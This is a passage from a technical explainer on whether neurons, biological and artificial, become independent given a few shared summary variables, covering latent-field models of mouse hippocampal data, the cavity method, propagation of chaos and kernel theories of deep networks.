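Neuroscientists have already asked whether a few shared variables can account for the collective behaviour of many neurons. Experimenters had recorded more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, while the animal ran repeatedly along a virtual track. They merged the most strongly correlated neurons into pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on, and tracked how the statistics changed with group size $K$. Several statistics followed power laws, growing or shrinking as a fixed power of $K$. Physicists associate such laws with a critical state, the point at which a material is about to change phase, so the results suggested that the interactions between the neurons were finely tuned.

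Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated 1,024 binary neurons that do not interact with each other. The model has ten latent fields, which are unobserved signals that drift slowly and randomly and could represent things like arousal or head position. Every neuron responds to all ten fields with its own random strengths, and half of the neurons also respond to the animal's position on the track. Given the fields, the neurons are independent by construction. They then applied the same merging procedure to the simulated activity.

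| Statistic | Exponent in the mouse | Exponent in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a group's activity | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 1.37 ± 0.01 |
| Free energy, from the probability that a whole group is silent | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Correlation time of a group | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

The first exponent would be 1 for fully independent neurons and 2 for neurons that all did the same thing. The agreement is good overall, but the free-energy exponents, though close, differ by more than their error bars. The value for the correlation time doesn't match the one from this recording. It matches only the average over three recordings, 0.22, and the values varied a good deal between recordings.

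The model's behavior also depends on the number of shared variables. The power laws appear only with about five or more latent fields, and only if at least half of the neurons respond to them. Position signals alone produce no scaling, so Morrell and colleagues predict that even place cells, which fire at particular locations, must respond to something other than location. Other features hardly matter, and the power laws hold across a wide range of time constants and response strengths.

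This is indirect evidence for conditional independence. The researchers compared summary statistics of simulated and real populations. They did not fit the fields to the recording and measure how much dependence remained between the mouse's neurons, as step 4 of the test requires. Their result shows that a few shared variables are enough to produce these statistics, so the power laws don't prove that there are direct, finely tuned interactions.

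A follow-up, *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023), applied the same kind of model to avalanches, which are unbroken bursts of activity in a population. Theory predicts a relation between the exponents for the size and duration of avalanches in a critical system. With five latent variables, the model satisfied this relation, and the predicted and measured exponents were both 1.24. With a single latent variable, the model failed when the variable changed at a moderate speed but succeeded when it changed slowly enough. So one can't infer even the number of shared variables from such statistics. The paper also leaves open where the variables originate, which could be in other brain areas or in the activity of the recorded neurons themselves.

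## How does the cavity argument separate the neurons of a two-layer network?

A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons between its input and its output. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of weights entering neuron $i$, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $a_i$ is the weight from the neuron to the output. The hidden neurons are not connected to each other. They become dependent across training runs only because the training loss depends on the sum of their weighted activations, so the best weights for one neuron depend on what the others contribute.

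The cavity method measures the strength of this dependence. We take one neuron out of the network, describe the network that remains, and put the neuron back.

### Squared error couples every pair of neurons

The calculation is easiest for gradient descent with two additions: weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and a little Gaussian noise at each step. After enough steps, the weights of such a network are a random draw from the posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* starts from this fact. With constants set to one, the posterior is

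$$P\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_0(a_i,w_i)\;\exp\!\Big(-N\big\langle (f(x)-y(x))^2\big\rangle\Big)$$

where $p_0$ is the prior distribution of one neuron's weights, $y$ is the target, and angle brackets average over the training inputs. The factor $N$ in the exponent means that wider networks train with less noise. Without it, the data would have no effect at large width, as a comparison below shows.

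Write $g_i(x)=a_i\phi(w_i\cdot x)$ for the contribution of neuron $i$. Expanding the square gives

$$N\big\langle (f-y)^2\big\rangle=\frac1N\sum_i\langle g_i^2\rangle+\frac2N\sum_{i<j}\langle g_ig_j\rangle-2\sum_i\langle g_i\,y\rangle+N\langle y^2\rangle$$

The first sum penalises large contributions, and the third rewards contributions that line up with the target. Both involve one neuron at a time, so only the second sum links the neurons. It runs over all pairs with a strength of order $1/N$, as in the magnet, but with the opposite sign. Neurons therefore repel one another instead of attracting as the magnet's spins do, because two neurons that make the same contribution raise the penalty.

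### Taking one neuron out and putting it back

Let $f_{\text{rest}}$ be the output of the network without neuron 1, still divided by $N$. Since $f=f_{\text{rest}}+g_1/N$,

$$N\big\langle (f-y)^2\big\rangle=N\big\langle (f_{\text{rest}}-y)^2\big\rangle-2\big\langle g_1\,(y-f_{\text{rest}})\big\rangle+\frac1N\langle g_1^2\rangle$$

This is exact. The first term doesn't involve neuron 1, and the last one vanishes as the network gets wider. The other neurons affect neuron 1 only through the middle term, where they appear only in $y-f_{\text{rest}}$, the target minus their combined output. The shared summary is therefore the network's output. It has one number per training input, however many neurons there are, and is computed the same way in every run.

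The output of the rest is an average over $N-1$ contributions, so from run to run it varies only by about $1/\sqrt N$ around some mean $m(x)$. Replacing it with that mean gives the distribution of a single neuron:

$$p(a,w)\;\propto\;p_0(a,w)\,\exp\!\Big(2\big\langle a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,(y(x)-m(x))\big\rangle\Big)$$

Neuron 1 was an arbitrary choice, so every neuron has this distribution. Their average contribution must then reproduce the output that we assumed:

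$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\big]$$

This plays the role that $m=\tanh(\beta m)$ played for the magnet. The unknown is now a function, but only its values on the training inputs enter the equation. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* writes it as a sum of fixed basis functions and solves for the coefficients, each of which is an order parameter. (The theory predicts when trained networks begin to learn features better than it predicts how much they then improve.)

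### Counting the powers of N

The derivation dropped three effects. The first, the term $\langle g_1^2\rangle/N$, is of order $1/N$. The second, the run-to-run variation of $f_{\text{rest}}$, has size $1/\sqrt N$, but it is as often positive as negative, so its first-order effect averages out. This leaves a contribution that depends on the variance of $f_{\text{rest}}$, which is also of order $1/N$.

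The third is the reaction of the other neurons. Putting neuron 1 back adds $-2\langle g_1g_j\rangle/N$ to the exponent of every other neuron $j$, which moves that neuron's average contribution by order $1/N$. The output divides the sum of these $N$ contributions by $N$, so $f_{\text{rest}}$ also moves by order $1/N$. Neuron 1 therefore affects itself through the other neurons at that order.

In other systems the reaction is much larger. Advani and colleagues apply the cavity method to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, whose random couplings have size $1/\sqrt N$. Inserting a spin shifts each of the others by about $1/\sqrt N$, and each acts back on the new spin through the same coupling. These $N$ reactions each have size about $1/N$ and all have the same sign, so their sum is of order one. The field at the site is close to Gaussian before the spin is inserted, at least if the system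 has a single stable state, but it is no longer Gaussian afterward.

The same happens if we remove a training example instead of a neuron. Wong, Li and Luo (2000), in *Mean-field theory of learning*, studied a perceptron, a network with a single output neuron, and compared its activation on an example before and after that example joins the training set. Each weight changes only slightly, but all the changes line up with the example, so the activation moves by a finite amount. Their theory includes this reaction. In one simulation, it predicted that the activation on absent examples would be Gaussian with variance 0.499, and the measured variance was also 0.499. The cavity method can therefore handle a strong reaction, but the two-layer network differs from the perceptron in that its reaction is negligible.

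Removing two neurons at once shows what dependence remains between them. They interact directly through $-2\langle g_1g_2\rangle/N$, and both respond to the same small variation in the output of the other neurons. Both effects are of order $1/N$, so the covariance of any two neurons is also of order $1/N$. When correlation is weak, mutual information scales as its square, so the mutual information between two neurons is of order $1/N^2$.

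### A network solvable by hand

Suppose each of the $N$ neurons has one incoming weight $w_i$, one outgoing weight $a_i$ and no activation function, and the only training input is 1. The output is then $f=\frac1N\sum_i a_iw_i$. Suppose also that the target is 1, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior is proportional to the prior times $\exp(-N(f-1)^2)$.

The single-neuron distribution is then

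$$p(a,w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{a^2}{2}-\frac{w^2}{2}+L\,aw\Big),\qquad L=2(1-m)$$

This is a two-dimensional Gaussian in which $a$ and $w$ have correlation $L$ and their product has mean $L/(1-L^2)$. Self-consistency requires that mean to equal $m$:

$$m=\frac{L}{1-L^2}$$

The two equations together give the cubic $L^3-2L^2-3L+2=0$, whose only root between $-1$ and 1 is $L\approx0.53$. The average output is $m\approx0.735$, which is below 1 because the prior pulls the weights towards zero.

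Repeating the loop worked for the magnet but fails here. A first guess of 0.7 for $m$ gives 0.94, then 0.13, and the next step produces no valid distribution. The neurons repel each other, so if the rest of the network produces too much, a new neuron produces less, and the guesses overshoot in alternating directions. This repulsion also guarantees that there is only one solution, because the response falls as the assumed output rises, and the two can be equal only once. The magnet's spins instead attract each other, and above coupling 1 its equation has three solutions: zero, which is unstable, and the two opposite values that the average spin can take.

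Training has changed each neuron considerably. Under the prior, $a$ and $w$ have the same sign half the time. In the trained network, their signs match in about 68% of neurons, and the mutual information between the two weights is about 0.24 bits.

Between neurons there is almost nothing. To see how much, complete the square around $m$. The posterior turns out to be exactly

$$P\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(a_i,w_i)\;\times\;e^{-N(f-m)^2}$$

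so all the dependence between neurons sits in one extra factor. Independent draws from $p$ would give the output a variance of about $2.47/N$, and the factor narrows this to about $0.42/N$. Sharing the difference among the pairs gives the products $a_1w_1$ and $a_2w_2$ of two neurons a covariance of about $-2.05/N$. Direct repulsion alone would give $-12.2/N$, but the other neurons shift in response and offset about five sixths of it. With 1,000 neurons, the correlation between the two products is about $-0.0008$, and one neuron carries about half a millionth of a bit about another.

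The dependence is easy to detect in the layer as a whole. With 1,000 neurons, the output lies within 0.03 of its mean in about 86% of runs, compared with only 45% if the neurons were drawn independently. The total correlation of the layer is about 0.69 bits and doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. This is tiny per neuron, and negligible beside the roughly 237 bits that link the two weights inside each of the 1,000 neurons, but it is enough to keep the output closer to its mean.

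### Why no real field separates the neurons exactly

Repulsion changes one sign in the Gaussian identity that separated the magnet's spins. Writing $S$ for the sum of the products $a_iw_i$,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{S^2}{N}\Big)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2}+i\,x\,S\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\Big)dx$$

The right-hand side still splits into one factor per neuron, but each factor contains the imaginary unit $i$, and a complex number cannot be a probability. The formula is still useful for calculation, because at large $N$ the integral is dominated by a point where $x$ is imaginary. The factors are real there, and the result is the single-neuron distribution with the correct $L$. But $x$ is not a random quantity that an observer could learn and hold fixed. This agrees with the general rule for the magnet's field, since identical parts that are independent given some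 variable cannot have negative covariance. The neurons are therefore independent only to leading order at large width.

Holding the actual output fixed does not help either. It leaves a covariance of about $-2.47/N$, slightly further from zero than the $-2.05/N$ without conditioning. The data already determine the output to within about 0.02, so fixing its exact value removes almost no uncertainty. It does constrain the sum of the neurons' contributions, which makes the covariance more negative.

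This network passes the fair test without conditioning on a summary. The summary has the same value in every run, so conditioning on it changes nothing. Conditioning matters when the value differs between runs. Suppose half the networks train on the target 1 and half on the target $-1$. The average output is then 0.735 or $-0.735$, and the products of two neurons have a covariance of about 0.54 over all runs. Among runs with the same sign of output, the covariance drops back to about $-2/N$. The magnet shows the same pattern, with the magnetisation in place of the target.

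All of these statements concern independence across runs, not across inputs.

### Theorems on the remaining dependence

Mathematicians call a system chaotic in this sense if any fixed number of its particles become independent as the system grows. Equivalently, the distribution of the particles' states across the whole population approaches one fixed distribution. Lacker (2021), in *Quantitative approximate independence for continuous mean field Gibbs measures*, traces the term to Mark Kac's work on the theory of gases.

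The older way to bound the dependence starts from the relative entropy of the whole system from independent draws. If this total stays bounded, as it does in the example (0.69 bits), then the relative entropy for a group of $k$ particles is at most order $k/N$. Lacker improved this to order $(k/N)^2$ and showed with a Gaussian example that no better rate is possible. The probability of any event involving the group then differs from its value under independence by at most order $k/N$. Lacker's theorem requires the noise to be strong compared with the interaction.

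Ren and Wang (2024), in *Size of chaos for Gibbs measures of mean field interacting diffusions*, removed that requirement for interactions with the repulsive structure of squared loss. They give as an example a two-layer network with a smooth, bounded activation function. Their theorem does not cover the hand-solvable network, because the product $aw$ is unbounded, but two of that network's neurons still follow the same rate.

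The constants in Ren and Wang's bound are far too large for real networks. The bound depends on a ratio $\alpha$ that compares the strength of the interaction with how firmly the noise and the prior control a single neuron. With $\alpha=1$ and three weights per neuron, it limits the relative entropy of two neurons to about $10^{15}/N^2$. Ren and Wang quote an earlier bound by Kook and colleagues that gives $99/N$, so the new bound is tighter only above roughly ten trillion neurons. They believe that the strong dependence on $\alpha$ comes from their method of proof. The calculation for the hand-solvable network supports this, since it gives about $0.35/N^2$.

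No such theorem can extend to the whole layer. *Propagation of chaos and residual dependence in Gibbs measures on finite sets* (2024) shows that the magnet's dividing line, between groups that are a vanishing fraction of the system and those that are a fixed fraction, also applies to units that can take any finite number of values.

### Independence without learning

Much of the literature on very wide networks divides the output by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$ and keeps the noise fixed. The hand-solvable network shows how much this matters. These are its values with 1,000 neurons:

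| Output | Penalty in the exponent | Correlation of $a$ and $w$ within a neuron | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac1N\sum a_iw_i$ | $N(f-1)^2$ | 0.53 | 0.735 |
| $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum a_iw_i$ | $(f-1)^2$ | 0.021 | 0.667 |
| $\frac1N\sum a_iw_i$ | $(f-1)^2$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The first row shows mean-field scaling with the noise reduced in proportion to width. An average over neurons can reach 0.735 only if the typical neuron learns.

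The second row is the kernel regime. Repeating the cavity steps with $\sqrt N$ gives each neuron a correlation of $2(1-m)/\sqrt N$. The output adds up $N$ of these small effects and divides by $\sqrt N$, so $m=2(1-m)$ and the average output is two thirds. The network fits the target about as well as in the first row, but each neuron's distribution is almost exactly the prior, its random starting distribution. In the limit of infinite width, the two distributions are the same, and learning reduces to regression with a fixed kernel, a table of how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. In this example the kernel is the single number 1.

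In the third row, the output is divided by $N$ but the noise stays fixed. The prior then overwhelms the data, and the network learns nothing.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the difference by how far the weights move during training. With $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$, which is too little to change the kernel. With $1/N$ scaling, the weights move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so the hidden layer's representation changes.

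The neurons are nearly independent in all three rows, but in the last two this is close to trivial, since they were independent before training and have hardly changed. An experimenter who finds independent neurons therefore also has to show that they learned something. Vaintrob and Greenspan stress that the neurons freeze because of the scaling, not because of infinite width as such. They say the kernel regime works well enough for recognising handwritten digits, but on modular addition, where a network adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, the known versions only memorise the training examples.

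### Gradient descent and the propagation of chaos

Most networks train by gradient descent without deliberately added noise. The weights of different neurons start out independent. If they remain independent during training, physicists call this propagation of chaos.

The hand-solvable network can answer this too. With time measured so that neurons move at a rate that doesn't depend on width, gradient descent on $(f-1)^2$ obeys

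$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=2(1-f)\,w_i,\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=2(1-f)\,a_i$$

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that training multiplies $a_i+w_i$ by $e^{R}$ and $a_i-w_i$ by $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the error $2(1-f)$ accumulated over time. So each neuron's final weights depend on its own starting weights and on one number, $R$, that all neurons share.

At infinite width, the output is $\sinh 2R$ and training ends when it reaches 1, at $R\approx0.441$. That value is the same in every run, so the neurons stay exactly independent, and the correlation between $a$ and $w$ within each neuron rises from 0 to 0.71. With 1,000 neurons, $R$ depends slightly on every neuron's starting weights and varies by about 0.02 between runs. At the end of training the output is exactly 1, so the products $a_iw_i$ add up to $N$ in every run. The correlation between any two of these products is therefore $-1/(N-1)$,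 or about $-0.001$. Any two neurons are almost independent, but the layer as a whole is not, because independent draws would satisfy the constraint on the sum with probability zero.

Around 2018, four groups worked out the corresponding limit for general two-layer networks, as *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* recounts. In this limit, the distribution of the neurons' weights follows a deterministic path. One of the groups, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, proved that the distribution converges to this path over any fixed training time as the width grows. This convergence is equivalent to any few neurons becoming independent, so they become independent over the same training time.

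A standard proof gives each neuron an imaginary twin. The twin starts with the same weights but moves as if it belonged to the infinitely wide network. Twins never influence one another, so they stay exactly independent, and it remains to show that real neurons stay close to their twins. Random sampling makes the output of $N$ twins differ from the infinite-width output by about $1/\sqrt N$. That difference pushes the real neurons slightly off course, which changes the output again and pushes them further. In the worst case, the gap grows in proportion to its own size, so the squared error in the output can be as large as

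$$e^{Ct}\times\frac{\text{a polynomial in }d}{N}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ measures how sharply the gradient can change. With $C=1$, the exponential reaches about 500 million by time 20, and the bound is uninformative for any smaller network.

### Longer training

Many learning problems take far longer than that. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) considers targets that depend on the input only through its position along one hidden direction. A random neuron points almost at right angles to that direction, and the early gradient does little to turn it. For targets of a certain difficulty, the training time grows like $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so 100 inputs take a time on the order of 10,000. A bound that grows exponentially with training time would then require an impractically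 large number of neurons.

They proved that the distance between the real and ideal populations of neurons grows at most polynomially with training time and shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, given at least as many training examples as neurons. The bound holds until the network has learned the target. It requires that a neuron close to a correct solution converges to it, and that disturbing one neuron has little effect on the average of the others. As far as they know, this is the first such result to cover training times longer than $\log d$ with only a polynomial number of neurons.

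Another approach is to add noise, which makes the effect of small displacements of the neurons fade over time. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses this approach to obtain an error term of order $1/N$. It requires the noise to move a neuron through its distribution given all the others, which is the distribution the cavity method studies, at some minimum rate. Glasgow and colleagues point out that bounds of this type hold at all training times, but the rate can be so slow that training takes exponentially long.

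*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a bound that holds for all times without noise. It splits the growth of the gap between real neurons and their twins into two parts. One part can amplify the gap, but its strength is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining error, so it weakens as the network learns. The other part comes from repulsion between neurons. If displaced neurons push the output too high, the gradient pushes it back down, which shrinks the gap.

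The total amplification over all of training is therefore finite if the infinitely wide network learns fast enough. If its error falls like $t^{-c}$ with $c$ greater than 2, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs stays below a polynomial in $d$ times $N^{-c/6}$, or times $N^{-1}$ once $c$ exceeds 6. For $c=3$, the factor in $N$ is $1/\sqrt N$. The proof also covers finite training sets and step sizes, but it needs a smooth activation function and can fail for the commonly used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

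The bound covers only the output, and Glasgow and Bruna explain why a similar bound on individual neurons may not hold. Some combined changes to the weights hardly affect the output, so almost nothing pulls the neurons back in those directions, and a small constant push can move them far. In Glasgow and Bruna's simplified model of this effect, one can choose the numbers so that the weights drift a distance of 1.26 from their ideal positions by time 40,000, while the output error never exceeds 0.01. A very wide network can therefore keep computing the right function while its neurons drift away from their independent twins, so a bound on the output cannot show that the neurons are still independent late in training.

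## What serves as the summary in a deep network?

In a two-layer network, each neuron depends on the others only through the network's output, so the output on the training inputs serves as the summary. Deeper networks are more complicated because a neuron in the second hidden layer takes its inputs from the first, and a neuron in the first affects the output only through the layers above. Physicists handle both connections with one kernel per layer. Each kernel is a table of similarities that stays fixed in the kernel regime but changes during training under mean-field scaling.

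### One kernel per layer

Let the network have $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons each, and let there be $P$ training inputs. Before applying its activation function $\phi$, neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ computes a weighted sum, its preactivation:

$$h_i^{\ell}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}\,\phi\big(h_j^{\ell-1}(x)\big)$$

Consider an untrained network first, with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1. If we know the activations in the layer below, a neuron's preactivations on the $P$ inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

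$$K_{\ell-1}(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi\big(h_j^{\ell-1}(x)\big)\,\phi\big(h_j^{\ell-1}(x')\big)$$

The summary for layer $\ell$ is the kernel of the layer below. The neurons in layer $\ell$ have separate weights, so they are exactly independent given this kernel, at any width. Without conditioning on it, they are slightly dependent. Suppose the layer below has 1,000 neurons whose activations on some input are standard Gaussians. The kernel entry for that input varies by about 4.5% between random networks, and it sets the shared variance of the preactivations in layer $\ell$. Two of those preactivations are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of about 0.001.

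Training adds an influence from above, which Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, work out for the posterior. In the two-layer network, a neuron with outgoing weight $a$ became more probable by a factor $e^{ac}$, where $c$ measures how well its activations line up with the remaining error. Averaging over a Gaussian $a$ turns this factor into $e^{c^2/2}$, which depends on the activations only through products of pairs. The same form holds in every layer of a deep network. With constants set to one, the preactivations $h$ of a single neuron, a list of $P$ numbers, have the distribution

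$$p_\ell(h)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,h^{\top}K_{\ell-1}^{-1}h+\tfrac12\,\phi(h)^{\top}B_\ell\,\phi(h)\Big)$$

The first term is the Gaussian from the layer below. In the second, $B_\ell$ is another $P\times P$ table, which carries the influence of the layers above. Lauditi and colleagues call it the dual kernel and use the opposite sign. For the last hidden layer and squared error, its entry for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to the product of the network's errors on them. In earlier layers, the entry reflects how much it would help the layers above if the two inputs became more similar.

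The theory closes in a loop:

1. Guess the tables $K_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ for all layers. A random network's kernels, with every $B_\ell$ at zero, are a natural start.
2. Compute the single-neuron distribution in each layer.
3. Average $\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))$ over that distribution. The result must equal $K_\ell$.
4. Compute the output and its errors from the last kernel, and work the tables $B_\ell$ back down from them. Adjust the guesses until everything agrees.

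This has the same logic as $m=\tanh(\beta m)$, but the unknown is a set of tables instead of one number. Lauditi and colleagues solve it as an optimisation problem, adjusting the kernels in small steps and estimating the averages by sampling.

One case needs no sampling. Take a network with no activation function, training inputs that are orthogonal and of unit length, and a list of targets $y$ that also has length 1. Each kernel then differs from the input kernel only along the direction of the targets, where its size is a single number $c_\ell=y^\top K_\ell\,y$. An untrained network has $c_\ell=1$ in every layer. After training, $c_\ell$ grows by the same factor from each layer to the next:

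$$c_\ell=\Big(1+\frac{c_L}{(1/\beta+c_L)^2}\Big)^{\ell}$$

Here $1/\beta$ is the noise level. With $\beta=2$ and one hidden layer, the solution is 1.39, which is also the mean square of the incoming weights in the hand-solvable network. With three hidden layers, the values are 1.30, 1.69 and 2.20, so the layer nearest the output changes most. Lauditi and colleagues found that this growth matched the kernels of a network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

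Their evidence for nonlinear deep networks is weaker. They trained a network with five hidden layers on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and its kernels agreed with the theory. But they started the solver for the theory's equations from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The agreement shows that those kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but it doesn't show that the solver would have found them without that starting point.

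### Kernels that remember the training run

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) uses dynamical mean-field theory to follow ordinary gradient descent rather than the posterior. This theory applies the same loop to whole histories instead of final states.

Each step of gradient descent changes the weight between two neurons by a product of three things: the error on an example, the activation of the lower neuron, and a backward signal that measures how strongly the upper neuron's preactivation affects the output. Adding up the steps and substituting the result into the preactivation gives

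$$h_i^\ell(x,t)=(\text{part from the starting weights})+\gamma_0\int_0^t\!ds\sum_{x'}\Delta(x',s)\,K_{\ell-1}(x,t;x',s)\,g_i^\ell(x',s)$$

In this formula $\Delta$ is the error on training input $x'$ at an earlier time $s$, $g_i^\ell$ is the neuron's backward signal, and the constant $\gamma_0$ sets how strongly the hidden layers learn. A kernel entry replaces the sum over all the neurons in the layer below, and it now compares activations on two inputs at two times. The backward signals follow a matching equation that uses a second table, the gradient kernel, which measures how similar a layer's backward signals are. Given these tables, the neurons of the infinitely wide network are independent draws from one distribution of histories, and averaging over that distribution must reproduce the tables.

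In a deep network, unlike the two-layer one, a neuron's signal can travel up through the starting weights and return, because the same weights carry activations forward and gradients backward. The contribution of each weight between hidden layers is about $1/\sqrt N$ in size, like the couplings in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet, and the $N$ small reactions again add up to a finite one. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore need two more tables per layer to record these responses. Leaving them out works early in training or when the hidden layers barely learn, but fails otherwise.

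They compared the theory with networks of three hidden layers trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. At widths of about 500 and above, the predicted and measured kernels agreed almost perfectly. In a network of width 2,500, the spread of preactivations across neurons also matched, both before and after training. These comparisons test whether the loop gives the right averages, but they don't measure dependence between particular neurons and wouldn't detect a small remainder of order $1/N$. The derivation relies on physicists' heuristics and keeps the number of examples and the training time fixed while the width grows.

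In the hand-solvable network, gradient descent without noise raises the mean square of the incoming weights from 1 to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The formula that Bordelon and Pehlevan derive for two-layer linear networks gives the same final value.

### How many numbers are in the summary?

The table shows how many numbers are involved for a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, 1,000 training inputs and 100 recorded time steps. Kernels are symmetric, so only about half of their entries are distinct.

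| Description | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the training inputs | 1,000 |
| Posterior: $K_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ in every layer | about 5 million |
| Gradient descent: feature and gradient kernels in every layer | about 50 billion |
| The weights between the hidden layers | 4 million |

In this example the kernels are larger than the network they summarise. Bordelon and Pehlevan say the width must be much greater than the number of examples times the number of time steps for their method to take less memory than training the network.

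At infinite width, Bordelon and Pehlevan's kernels take the same values in every run, a consistency that de Finetti's theorem doesn't guarantee. Conditioning on a constant requires no information about the particular run, so only the dimensions of the summary that vary between runs matter for conditional independence. The total count still matters to someone who wants to understand the network, because they would have to explain all five million numbers even if those numbers are fixed.

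The kernels can be called low-dimensional if a short formula generates them. The linear example qualifies, since it needs only one number per layer, however many inputs there are. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) extends this to several classes. In its linear networks, the part that training adds to each kernel has at most as many independent directions as the network has outputs. For ten classes, the 55 independent entries of a symmetric ten-by-ten table are enough to calculate the learned part in every layer, given the inputs and targets.

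An even shorter description multiplies each layer's original kernel by one number. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) presents this as one of two current approaches to feature learning and explains how it relates to the other, in which the whole kernel adapts. A single multiplier can't make images of the same class more alike relative to images of different classes. Trained networks did group images this way in the experiments by Lauditi and colleagues, so the one-number description omits that change.

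The kernel also doesn't show how activity is spread across the neurons. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give two extreme cases for a task with two classes. In one, each class activates only one neuron, and in the other, each class activates half of the layer. The two kernels are the same up to an overall factor, but removing one active neuron would destroy the first network's ability to recognise a class and barely affect the second. To tell such cases apart, we need the single-neuron distribution, which also depends on the activation function and the tables $B_\ell$.

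Van Meegen and Sompolinsky calculated this distribution for networks with an S-shaped activation function, in a limit where the number of examples grows in proportion to the width. A neuron's outgoing weights take only a few combinations of values. Many neurons share each combination, and the combination corresponds to the set of classes that activate them. In ReLU networks, by contrast, a few neurons contribute most of the output, which is a problem for mean-field theory.

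### Neurons with jobs

Vaintrob informally describes the case where many neurons share a job. Each neuron in a layer has a job from a finite list, and the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is random, with a distribution that depends only on their jobs. The summary is the list of jobs, the fraction of neurons in each, and the table of weights between jobs.

In mean-field theory, neurons can be independent and still together compute something that none of them could compute alone, as a small circuit shows. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and the XOR of four bits is 1 if an odd number of them are. The circuit computes the XOR of four bits by taking the XOR of bits 1 and 2, the XOR of bits 3 and 4, and then the XOR of the two results. It computes each of these two-bit XORs as OR minus AND.

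Each neuron in the circuit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer computes four functions: the OR and AND of bits 1 and 2, and the OR and AND of bits 3 and 4. The second computes two functions of the first layer's outputs, as follows.

| Job in the second layer | Weight from each OR neuron | Weight from each AND neuron | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
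| OR of the two results | $+4/N$ | $-4/N$ | 0.5 |
| AND of the two results | $+4/N$ | $-4/N$ | 1.5 |

The output averages the second layer, with weight $+2$ for OR neurons and $-2$ for AND neurons. Suppose we assign each neuron's job independently and uniformly at random. About a quarter of the first layer then has each job, so each job contributes about 1 when its neurons are active, and the second layer receives the sum of the two XORs. With 1,000 neurons, random variation in the number of neurons per job gives this sum a standard deviation of at most 0.13, while the nearest threshold is 0.5 away, so the circuit almost always works.

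Knowing one neuron's job doesn't help us predict any other's, yet together the neurons compute a function that depends on all four bits, because the table of weights coordinates them. This independence requires redundancy, however. Four neurons would be enough for the first layer if someone assigned their jobs deliberately, but with 20 neurons and randomly assigned jobs, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 and the circuit would often fail.

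The independence here is across runs. Across inputs, two neurons with the same job always have the same activation, and the activations of neurons with different jobs are also dependent, because an AND neuron can be active only if the OR neurons for the same bits are.

Jobs also translate into kernels. If a fraction $p_a$ of the neurons has job $a$, and $v_a(x)$ is the activation of such a neuron on input $x$, then

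$$K(x,x')=\sum_a p_a\,v_a(x)\,v_a(x')$$

The first layer's kernel has 136 distinct entries for the circuit's 16 possible inputs, but four jobs generate all of them. The kernel does not uniquely determine the jobs, as the two extreme networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky show.

### When different runs find different circuits

The four bits can form pairs in three ways: 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Each pairing gives a working circuit. Suppose every training run settles on one pairing for the whole layer, with all three equally likely. If we then find a neuron that reads bits 1 and 2, we know that every other neuron in its layer reads either those two bits or bits 3 and 4. Across runs, one neuron therefore carries 1.58 bits of information about another, but none once the pairing is given.

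This is the magnet's two-way choice in a network that computes something, and here the neurons are independent only after conditioning on the summary. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) state the general result in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. They call a complete solution of the mean-field loop a vacuum, after the physicists' term for a system's possible ground states. At infinite width, the posterior is a mixture of the vacua with the lowest free energy, which is the remaining error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Any fixed number of neurons are independent given the vacuum. If only one vacuum has the lowest free energy, they are independent without conditioning.

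### How much a wide network can learn

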